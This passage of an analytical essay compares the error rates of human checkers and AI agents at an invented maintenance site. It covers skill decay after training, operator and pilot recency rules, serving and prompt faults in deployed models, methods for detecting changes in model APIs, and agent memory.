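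The comparison also favours the students. They had up to four sessions on this simulator, and with only ten scenarios for sixteen slots, every student must have repeated some. Part of what they learned was probably how Rancor works and how to handle those particular faults. They may also have overrated their progress, since by session 4 they rated their own awareness of the plant's state at 33.6 on a standard questionnaire, while the operators rated theirs at 20.2.

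Students from the same university department made 0.009 errors per task in one experiment and 0.0236 in the first session of the other. That gap is larger than the one between students and professionals in the first experiment, so factors such as training and the choice of scenarios may matter as much as years of service. An analyst who took a multiplier for inexperience from either experiment alone could choose anything from about 1.1 to 4.

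### How fast unused skill fades

Arthur and colleagues published the best-known review of skill loss in 1998. They gathered 189 results from 53 articles on people tested at the end of training and again after a period without practice. To compare different tasks, they divided each fall in average performance by the spread of scores between people, which gives the loss in standard deviations. After a loss of one standard deviation, a person who was average at the end of training would score better than only 16% of the group did then, and someone who was better than 90% would score better than only 61%.

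Tatel later applied the same method to older studies of procedures with a physical component, such as operating equipment, leaving out the purely mental exercises, such as memorising nonsense syllables, that the 1998 review had included. The table gives both sets of losses, with the number of results in brackets. The second column covers accuracy only.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues (1998), all skills | Tatel, physical procedures |
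|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

(The 1998 figure in the top row starts at one day. Three tests on the same day as training showed no loss.)

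Neither column rises steadily. In the first, people seem to have lost more after a week than after two months, which would make no sense for one person's memory. The rows contain different studies of different tasks, so a row with many skills that fade quickly shows a large loss whatever the interval. The figures for long intervals are also based on very little data. Arthur and colleagues' often-quoted loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, which Tatel's table lists as 1.27, comes from three results with a total of 275 participants.

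Mental skills appear to fade more than physical ones. In the 1998 review, the average loss was 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks, which depend on perception, problem-solving and decisions, and 0.75 for physical tasks, which depend on strength, endurance and coordination. These averages pool all the intervals between training and testing, and half of the results came from tests within a week of training, so they are weak evidence about loss after a year. Accuracy fell by 1.02 standard deviations and speed by 0.33. Work-order checking is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most, so it falls in the category with the greater average loss in both comparisons.

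Wang's dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covers only training relevant to workplaces and reports smaller losses. The average loss across 111 results was 0.38 standard deviations. Losses after more than a day ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear link to the length of the break. No break was longer than 180 days. People again lost more skill on tasks with high mental and low physical demands than on tasks with low mental and high physical demands.

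Tatel's main analysis is much larger and treats time as a continuous quantity. Its published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. If training cuts the checker's miss rate from 4% to 1%, and the accuracy result carries over, a checker who then spends 6.5 months on other work would return with a miss rate of about 2.5%.

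That figure could easily be wrong for any given job. Tatel counted only skills with a physical component, so reading orders falls outside the analysis and may fade faster. Even after adjusting for the length of the break, 83% of the remaining variation in accuracy results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The dataset has more long breaks than earlier reviews, but only 14 of its 493 intervals were longer than a year.

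Still, the result seems to conflict with IDHEAS-ECA, which raises the error probability by only 20% when operators get refresher training every 6 to 12 months. Both could be right if operators keep practising at work between courses. For tasks that never come up at work, such as responding to a major leak, 20% looks too low.

People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In 1906 the psychologist Swift reported that he had taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained in 11 days. How much a refresher helps depends on how thorough the original training was. MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, reviewed an experiment on a tracking task in which rehearsing the whole task helped people who had trained for up to five days but made no difference to those who had trained for ten.

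Crew members can refresh their skills alone or together. Arthur (2025) found that a little individual practice after a long break did much to restore a team's performance, but a little team practice did not do the same for individuals. Full-crew simulator sessions may therefore be a poor way to refresh each member's own skills, even though they most resemble the real job.

### Expiry dates for reactor operators and pilots

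Regulators can't measure how quickly each operator forgets, so they set a minimum amount of recent practice. In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules (10 CFR 55.53) require operators at power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to remain active. Operators who fall short keep their licences, but before returning to the controls they must complete 40 hours of shift duties, including a full tour of the plant, under the direction of an active colleague. The plant must also certify that their qualifications are current.

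Regular shifts keep operators practised in routine work but do little to prepare them for emergencies, which most never see outside a simulator. Section 55.59 therefore adds a requalification programme that runs in continuous cycles of no more than two years. Operators take a comprehensive written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. They also practise a prescribed list of operations, some of them annually, such as a start-up and a loss of coolant, and others every two years. In the checker's weighted sum, the shift rule helps keep the error rate low on routine cases, and requalification does the same for rare ones.

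Pilots face similar limits. Under US rules, a pilot may carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and three landings in the same category and class of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Airline pilots must do the same in the type of aeroplane they fly, but may use an approved simulator. Pilots who fly on instruments alone must have flown six instrument approaches and practised holding and tracking a course in the past six months. If this qualification lapses for more than six months, they must pass a proficiency check with an examiner or instructor.

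At 0.08 standard deviations a month, a pilot who doesn't fly for 90 days would lose about a quarter of a standard deviation, which seems tolerable. The reactor rule permits a longer gap than the pilots' rolling 90-day window because it counts by calendar quarter. An operator can satisfy it for two quarters by working seven shifts in the first week of January and seven more in the last week of June, with more than five months in between. According to the meta-analysis, that is nearly long enough to lose half the accuracy gained in training.

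Skill declines gradually, but an expiry date at the end of a quarter turns that decline into a yes-or-no decision. The main advantage of an expiry date is that anyone can check it. A regulator can count shifts in a logbook, but would need data from thousands of demands on an operator to see whether the error rate had risen from 1% to 1.2%.

It is also difficult to tell whether checkers have regained their skill after a break. Suppose the invented site copies the 40-hour rule for returning checkers, has them read every order for five days and audits the results. Each checker would face about 50 defective orders. Someone who misses 10% of omissions has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 without a miss, so the audit would almost certainly find at least one. The chance of a clean record is 36% at a miss rate of 2%, and 61% at 1%. An audit of 40 hours' work can therefore reveal that a checker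 has slipped back to beginner level, but can't show whether the person is as good as before the break.

### Differences training

Recency rules address changes in pilots. A pilot's job also changes when the airline buys a new variant of an aircraft the pilot already flies. Retraining pilots from scratch would repeat most of what they already know, but letting them fly the variant unprepared could be dangerous. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore scales the training to the size of the difference between the aircraft, using five levels.

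| Level | Minimum training for the new variant |
|---|---|
| A | Pilots read a bulletin or handout on their own |
| B | Pilots take a lecture, video or computer course |
| C | Pilots practise on a device that reproduces the changed system |
| D | Pilots practise manoeuvres in an advanced training device or simulator |
| E | Pilots take a full course in a simulator or the aircraft, normally for a new type rating |

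The divisions between levels follow the kind of learning a change requires. Pilots can learn a new fact, such as the location of a relabelled switch, by reading, but they have to practise a new manual action that they must perform quickly. The FAA assigns separate levels for training, checks and recent experience, so a variant may require a short course at the start but regular practice afterwards.

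The FAA starts with the manufacturer's list of differences between the old aircraft and the new one, then tests the differences in flight. Pilots who know the old aircraft fly the new one to show whether it handles the same way. For larger differences, a sample of pilots takes the proposed course and then a flight check in the new variant. If they do badly, the course is inadequate. These tests matter because they show how people with old habits perform on the new equipment.

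The system depends on evaluators knowing about every relevant difference. For pilots moving from the previous Boeing 737 to the 737 MAX, the FAA settled on Level B training, so many prepared with a short computer course. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down repeatedly when a single sensor failed, but neither the course nor the pilots' manual mentioned it. The two variants were similar enough in normal flight for a computer course, but they differed in this rare failure, when pilots' existing habits helped least. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, the FAA required every MAX pilot to train in a full flight simulator before the aircraft returned to service.

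### When a workforce changes overnight

Human error rates can change as suddenly as those of a model after an update. The most common cause is crew turnover. Suppose six checkers share the orders equally and each misses 1% of omissions. One retires, and the replacement starts at 4%. The site's overall miss rate immediately rises to 1.5%, although nobody's skill has changed. A reliability figure from the month before is now out of date because it was measured on a different group.

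Turnover affects only one checker's share of the work, but a new procedure affects every checker at once. If the site reverses its convention for listing valves, all six veterans bring the same old habit to the new format. Under the HEART unlearning condition, the analyst in the earlier example estimated a 4% miss rate for such veterans, which would quadruple the misses among all the orders rather than a sixth of them. Adding a second experienced checker would also help less than usual, because both would be prone to the same mistake.

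Redesigned controls work in a similar way. An operator who has reached for the same switch for ten years may reach for its old position under pressure, long after learning where it has moved. Tatel describes the two classic explanations of skill loss: memory traces weaken with disuse, and new skills interfere with retrieving old ones. The operators most at risk from interference are then those who go back and forth between the old and new designs, for example at a site that modernises one control room at a time.

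Donner and Hardy's curves suggest that such setbacks are often short, since most people whose performance dipped after they changed strategy soon surpassed their earlier level. But those people chose when to change, saw a score after every exercise and faced no consequences for a bad one. A checker whose employer imposes a new format gets no score, so unless somebody audits the orders and reports the misses back, veterans may keep making the same error for months without knowing it.

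## What can change while a model's weights stay fixed

Between version updates, the invented site's agent might start to miss more omissions because the provider has moved the model to other chips, someone has reworded an instruction, the drawing search has broken or the planners are writing different orders. Who can notice each of these changes depends on where it happens.

| What changes | Example at the site | Who can see the change |
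|---|---|---|
| Serving stack | The provider installs faster code for choosing words | Usually only the provider |
| Settings and prompts | The provider lowers the default amount of reasoning, or an engineer shortens the instructions | Whoever made the change |
| Tools and data sources | The drawing search returns an old revision | The site's engineers, if they log what the agent reads |
| Incoming work | An overhaul brings more unusual jobs | The site, but rarely the provider |

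### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the company's serving stack. Anthropic runs the same models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimised code.

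One fault sent some ordinary requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers the company had configured for a service it was preparing, which would accept inputs of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). Only a small share of requests was affected until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers sent many more there.

Another fault came from a configuration error on the TPU servers. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

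The remaining fault affected how Claude chose the next token. Claude calculates a probability for every possible token and picks at random from the likely ones. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the likely tokens, but a bug in Google's compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results. A December 2024 workaround for a related problem had masked the bug. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause of the related problem. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next.

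| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September and reached all platforms by 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Faulty token choice | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

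(In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice, the Haiku fault ends a day later.)

The figure for the worst hour, on 31 August, is for Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic put the peak at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. These averages also don't show how unevenly the fault affected users. A server that had handled one request tended to get the follow-up requests too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. An agent that reads a batch of work orders in one session could therefore miss several omissions in a row, which violates the assumption of independent demands used to calculate the chance of a clean month.

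### Why the tests missed them

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system by hand, and gives the change to a small group of users first. These checks did not reproduce the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Their results were also noisy, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

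At the invented site, such a fault would be hard to find by counting errors. Suppose the agent normally misses 1% of omissions, and 10% when its request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall miss rate is 0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 10%, or 1.07%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the site would have to audit about 310,000 defective orders from before the fault and as many from after it. At ten a day, each set would take 85 years to collect. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests go to the wrong server, the miss rate would be 2.4%, but the site would probably have no defective orders then. Anthropic handles far more requests, but usually can't tell which answers are wrong.

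Direct tests of the software need far fewer cases. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck that there seemed to be no unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Such a test could check that the most likely token always stays among the candidates. It might still have missed this bug, which appeared only when the server processed certain numbers of requests together and could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic has since replaced the approximate method with an exact one, added a test for stray characters to its release process, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

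When OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, it found smaller serving faults but no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the company stopped using it. A separate bug in token selection, which could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Some serving faults are easy to notice. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026, demand exceeded the capacity of one group of servers for GPT-5.2, and conversations failed for about 105 minutes. If the site's agent returned an error message, a person could read the order instead, but a wrong answer that looks normal goes straight to the technician. Public notices do not always make clear which kind of fault has occurred. OpenAI's first notice about an incident opened on 27 October 2026, titled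 *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, did not specify whether answers were slow, missing or wrong.

### Settings and prompts

In April 2026, Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models, was unaffected. The changes therefore made the same weights perform worse in Anthropic's own coding agent but made no difference to a customer with a different scaffold.

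One of the changes was a deliberate trade-off between quality and speed. Claude can spend more or less time reasoning before it answers, and more reasoning generally improves its output. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In the company's tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic notified users in the program and let them choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.

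The other change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and normally no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) notes that the original tests were too narrow to detect a loss of that size.

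A prompt can also change without the company's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X were given a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

The site can easily keep a dated record of its own prompts and settings. If the provider allows it, the site can also set the amount of reasoning, so that a new default does not change the agent. It cannot record or control hidden instructions that the provider adds.

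### Tools and data sources

The third Claude Code fault was in the scaffold. When Claude works on a long task, the program normally sends Claude's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, so it can see why it made its previous choices. On 26 March, Anthropic began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them quicker to resume. The program should have done this once per session, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later step. As a result, Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

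The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that someone had left and resumed, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions that staff tried. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Claude Code saves records of its sessions, which gave users some evidence of their own. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the analysis, but the symptoms match closely. Users without such records could only report their impressions, and Anthropic had trouble telling those reports from normal variation in feedback.

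Tools can also fail without a clear error message. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by Fitch, an outside developer, describes one such fault, which reached Codex users on 1 October 2025. Programs that the agent started could run with different environment settings from the user's own, such as the list of places to look for software. OpenAI investigated that month but did not find the fault. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and the fix is dated the next day, 100 days after the first affected release.

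A similar fault on the invented site might make the drawing search return last year's revision. The agent could then compare the order with that drawing correctly and still pass an order that lacks an isolation. In an error count this looks like a model failure, but switching to a better model would not help. Engineers can find the cause if the scaffold records which drawing and revision the agent read for each order.

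### When the work changes

A different mix of cases can also raise the overall error rate, as the earlier weighted sum showed. Suppose that the agent misses 0.1% of omissions on routine orders and 2% on unusual ones, and that unusual jobs account for 5% of defective orders. The overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

During an overhaul, the unusual share rises to 20%:

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48%

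The miss rate is now almost two and a half times as high. Over a year with ten defective orders a day, expected misses would rise from about 7 to about 18.

The site could need a long time to collect enough misses to detect this. It can see the change in the mix within a day, because unusual orders rise from about 25 to 100 of the 500 if defects are equally common in both kinds. If the miss rate for each kind of order hasn't changed, the site can calculate the new overall rate without retesting the agent.

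The calculation is only as accurate as the miss rate used for unusual orders, which is usually less certain than the routine rate. A test of 1,000 defective orders in the old mix would include only 50 unusual ones. If the agent missed one of those, its estimated miss rate on unusual orders would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 10.6%. During the overhaul, with unusual orders at 20%, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.2%, even if the routine rate were exact.

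The Codex investigation gives a real example of changing use. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, Codex has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. Tibo reports that a growing percentage of sessions used this feature, and that tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, although the typical length of a session had stayed fairly steady. The same model could therefore make more errors on average because people had started to use it under harder conditions. OpenAI had encouraged part of this shift by adding the summary feature, so both the scaffold and users' habits had changed.

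Habits can also affect the number of demands. If planners learn that the agent catches most omissions, they may check their own orders less carefully. Suppose the share of orders that omit a necessary isolation rises from 2% to 4%. The agent then receives twenty defective orders a day instead of ten and lets twice as many through. Its miss rate stays the same, so a site that monitored only that rate would not notice that the risk had doubled.

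### Knowledge that goes out of date

As equipment and rules change, more of what a model with fixed weights learned in training becomes wrong, so its error rate can rise between updates instead of staying flat. Suppose an agent misses 1% of omissions when the equipment matches its training and 10% when the equipment has changed since. If 12% of orders concern changed equipment after a year, the overall miss rate is 0.88 × 1% + 0.12 × 10%, or about 2.1%. The rate has gradually risen to roughly double its original level without an update or a software fault.

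Stale knowledge matters less if the agent reads current information instead of relying on memory. The site's agent looks up drawings, so a renumbered valve should cause no trouble as long as the drawing shows the new number. The agent then depends on the office that maintains the drawings. What the model learned in training can still affect what it looks for. If a new type of valve needs a second isolation, a model that learned the old design may not search for the rule. An agent can also get newer facts from notes it saved during earlier tasks, but these can go out of date too.

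To find stale knowledge, the site has to test the agent on recent changes. A fixed set of old orders would give the same miss rate every month, since neither the orders nor the weights would have changed. New test orders about equipment the site has modified in the past year would reveal where the agent's knowledge is out of date.

### Detecting a change from outside

Customers who notice a change in a model's behaviour often cannot tell what caused it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) list new weights, new safety policies, changes in the serving system and randomness as possible causes. In their small trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. But they found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so chance may explain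 the result.

The best-known supposed example of such drift comes from a study that compared two explicitly different versions of GPT-4, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. The share of the model's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chishti and colleagues cite the study but describe the fall as a change without a new version.

A customer can check for unannounced changes to a model by repeatedly sending it the same short prompts and comparing the answers statistically. Using full benchmarks instead is expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

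Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper method using token probabilities, which some providers return along with the text. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because a server processes several requests together, which affects the arithmetic for each. They therefore take ten samples from each of two periods, average the value for each token and measure the gap between the averages. They then shuffle the twenty samples between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large.

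A method that uses token probabilities to detect changes in a model was tested on 290 altered copies of five models, some with only one extra step of training. Detection power is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a test on a changed model scores higher than a test on an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. The method reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions. At the prices used in the study, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with token probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

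The false-alarm rate depends on where the user sets the threshold, so an AUC alone does not give it. Hourly monitoring means 8,760 tests a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. When the researchers monitored 189 live endpoints (an endpoint is one model from one provider) for more than four months, they therefore counted a change only if the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the number of real changes among the 37 is unknown.

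*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its text output alone. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned token probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. When randomness is set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, and one of the tokens then stops appearing.

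The researchers take 50 reference samples for each of five prompts, and later take three new samples for each. If two tokens are equally likely, the chance that three samples all show the same one is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so with only one prompt, an unchanged model would often seem to have lost a token. Averaging the differences over five prompts reduces these false alarms. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring.

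In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight shifts that lasted at least four days, the minimum they counted. One matched an entry in the public change log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two others may reflect a similar replacement. The other five are unconfirmed, so this trial does not give a false-alarm rate for real use either.

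Both methods could miss the faults that Anthropic described. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, fifteen samples have only an 11% chance of including at least one, and one odd answer would barely change the average. The 2026 changes to Claude Code did not affect the service that such monitors query, so the monitors would have found nothing while users of the coding agent got worse results.

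An alarm does not prove that the error rate has risen. OpenAI's engineers found that their software had started adding two blank lines around the description of Codex's tools, and concluded that this did not affect performance. A sensitive monitor might flag such a change. It would not detect an overhaul that more than doubles the agent's miss rate, because the monitor's own prompts stay the same.

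## Whether deployed agents learn from experience

Most of the changes described so far make a deployed agent worse. Human operators usually improve in service, so to compare them fairly, we also need to know whether an agent can improve. Experience can change the text an agent's model reads and any files the agent keeps. It usually doesn't change the model's weights, and in that sense *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) is right to describe the usual deployed model as a static artifact that "gains nothing from these interactions". Some researchers, however, do train the weights on what happens in service.

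| | Examples in one context | Memory store or skill library | Training in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system keeps | The text of the current session | Notes, past cases, procedures or code | Changed weights |
| How long it lasts | Until the session ends or the software trims the text | Until a person or program edits or deletes it | Until further training overwrites it |
| Who else receives it | Nobody | Every agent connected to the store | Every copy that runs the new weights |
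| Can people inspect it? | Yes, by reading it | Yes, by reading it | Only indirectly, by testing the model |
| How to undo it | Start a new session | Delete the entry or restore an earlier copy | Restore the old weights and lose everything learned since |

### Examples in one context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines a model's context as the set of tokens it receives when it generates an answer. Suppose an engineer starts a session by giving the checking agent five old work orders, each with its missing isolation marked, and then a new one. The model computes its answer from all of this text, so the examples can change what it checks for. Researchers call this in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the examples leave the context.

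If the site runs each order in a fresh session, nothing carries over from one order to the next. If the agent reads fifty orders in one session, a correction after order 12 can help it with order 40, but an earlier false assumption can also mislead it.

The gains from showing an agent its earlier interactions can be modest. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) tested three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on interactive psychological tasks. It compared four ways of supplying the earlier interactions with supplying none. Across 17 tasks, the history raised the average performance score by 0.075 (confidence interval 0.030 to 0.123), with gains in 14 of them. The best way to supply the history differed between tasks and models.

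### Notes that outlast the session

After each task, the agent or a second model records in a memory store what seems worth keeping, such as "pumps in building 4 have two electrical feeds". When a later task begins, the agent searches the store, and the software adds the matching entries to the context. The rest is ordinary in-context learning. A skill library works the same way but holds reusable procedures or program code.

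Each step can fail. The agent has to choose what to write before it knows which tasks will come, which Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats as the central difficulty. A useful note also has to be loaded back into the agent's context. Lorica's *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026) describes a system that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries before each task. The right rule was in storage on 154 occasions and reached the agent on 40 of them.

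Developers could use such stores in ordinary products by late 2026. Anthropic released a memory tool in public beta alongside its Sonnet 4.5 model in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, the model can create, read, change and delete files in a directory on the developer's infrastructure. In an internal test on search tasks, a feature that clears old tool results from the context improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory tool brought the improvement to 39%. The test shows that notes help with long tasks, but not that the model improves over months.

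Anthropic also hosts memory stores for customers of its Managed Agents service and keeps earlier versions of their entries. i-SCOOP reports that a customer can make a store read-only by archiving it, or delete it with its whole history. OpenAI's Codex keeps its memories as text files on the user's computer. ClawBeat's *Agents memory* (2026) explains that one model extracts notes from finished sessions and another merges them and removes duplicates.

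In a newer feature called Dreaming, a model rereads the logs of past sessions while the agent is idle, then corrects and reorganises the agent's notes. Mahes, a product manager at Anthropic, introduced it as a research preview. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives an example from the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had noted the wrong position for a building and kept falling into the same trap because it relied on the note. Dreaming checked the note against the original log and corrected the position, and Claude then got past that part of the game.

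### Training the weights in service

A system that trains a deployed agent records what the agent does, turns the records into training examples, updates the model's weights and redeploys the model. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores past attempts in a buffer and reuses them for training while the agent keeps working. On their one adversarial task, updating the weights helped more with later scenarios than in-context learning did, and caused less forgetting.

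Getting usable feedback is harder outside the laboratory. *Online Experiential Learning* points out that the provider's training computers usually can't access the customer's systems, and that real work rarely produces a numerical score. Its proposed method extracts lessons from written feedback, trains them into the weights, redeploys the model and repeats. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two routes, training and stored experience, under one protocol and suggests that training can improve how agents use what they have stored.

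These are research systems, whereas the memory features from Anthropic and OpenAI leave the weights unchanged. If the invented site's model trained every night, each of the year's 365 versions would handle only ten defective orders. Even a version that missed 10% of omissions would have a 35% chance of missing none that day. The site could estimate the average error rate across the year's versions, but it would know almost nothing about the current version's error rate.

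### How much agents improve

The clearest learning curves come from the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. Their agents served simulated customers under bank rules spread across about 700 documents. Without a memory store, Mistral Large solved about 6 of the 97 tasks per round and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24. With a memory store, the agents wrote down a lesson after each attempt. Some were told only whether they had succeeded, while others were also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

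| Agent with a memory store | Tasks solved in round 1 | Tasks solved in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, told only whether it succeeded | 5 | 14 |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 26 | 48 |

So an agent with fixed weights can improve a great deal. But Sonnet 5 still failed half the tasks in round 4, even though it had received the correct answer after every earlier failure. When Mistral Large solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task again in the next round only 65% of the time, compared with 83% for Sonnet 5.

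Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents did more than memorise answers to the repeated tasks, because the simulated customers behaved differently each time and the stored rules described situations. The lessons helped when a task was repeated, but the first-round results suggest they did little for tasks the agent had never seen. By the end of that round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first-round scores were statistically no better than those of agents without memory.

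In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in harder conditions. They took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, covering software repair, web research, customer service and other work. Each task appeared once per run, and the agents had to judge their own success. The researchers tried five ways of saving experience, from rewriting the agent's instructions to building a skill library, and repeated each run with the tasks in three orders. The table gives the average change in percentage points across the five methods.

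| Model | Score without saved experience | Separate memory for each benchmark | One memory, benchmarks in turn | One memory, tasks shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |

On 300 tasks, a gain of one percentage point means solving three more tasks. Some results also varied widely between runs. With one memory method, GPT-5.4 averaged 50% on the customer-service tasks, plus or minus 36 points. Yan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 solved too few tasks to collect useful experience. That may be right, but three models are too few to establish how many tasks a model must solve before it benefits, and Gemini gained more than the stronger Claude model.

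These averages include the first tasks of each run, when the store was nearly empty, so they understate the benefit of a full store. In *MemGuard* (2026), the success curve of ReasoningBank, an established memory method, rose only gradually above that of an agent without memory over successive tasks. Even so, the gap between the two experiments is large. Sonnet 5 gained more than 20 percentage points on repeated tasks with perfect feedback, while no model in *AgentStream* had an average gain of as much as three points on new tasks without such feedback.

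The invented site is somewhere in between. Many jobs recur, so a note about a particular pump could help every time that pump needs work. But the site would have to pay for audits to supply the corrections.

### When saved experience causes errors

An error saved in an agent's memory can lead to more errors later. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports this for a driving agent that saved its own imperfect routes and reused them as examples. It did worse than the same agent with correct routes in its memory. In *From Language to Action* (2026), robot-planning agents showed no clear benefit from memory. The researchers suspect that the agents sometimes misjudged failed plans and saved them as successes.

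Notes that were once correct can also make an agent perform worse when they go out of date. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that added notes but never changed or deleted them scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

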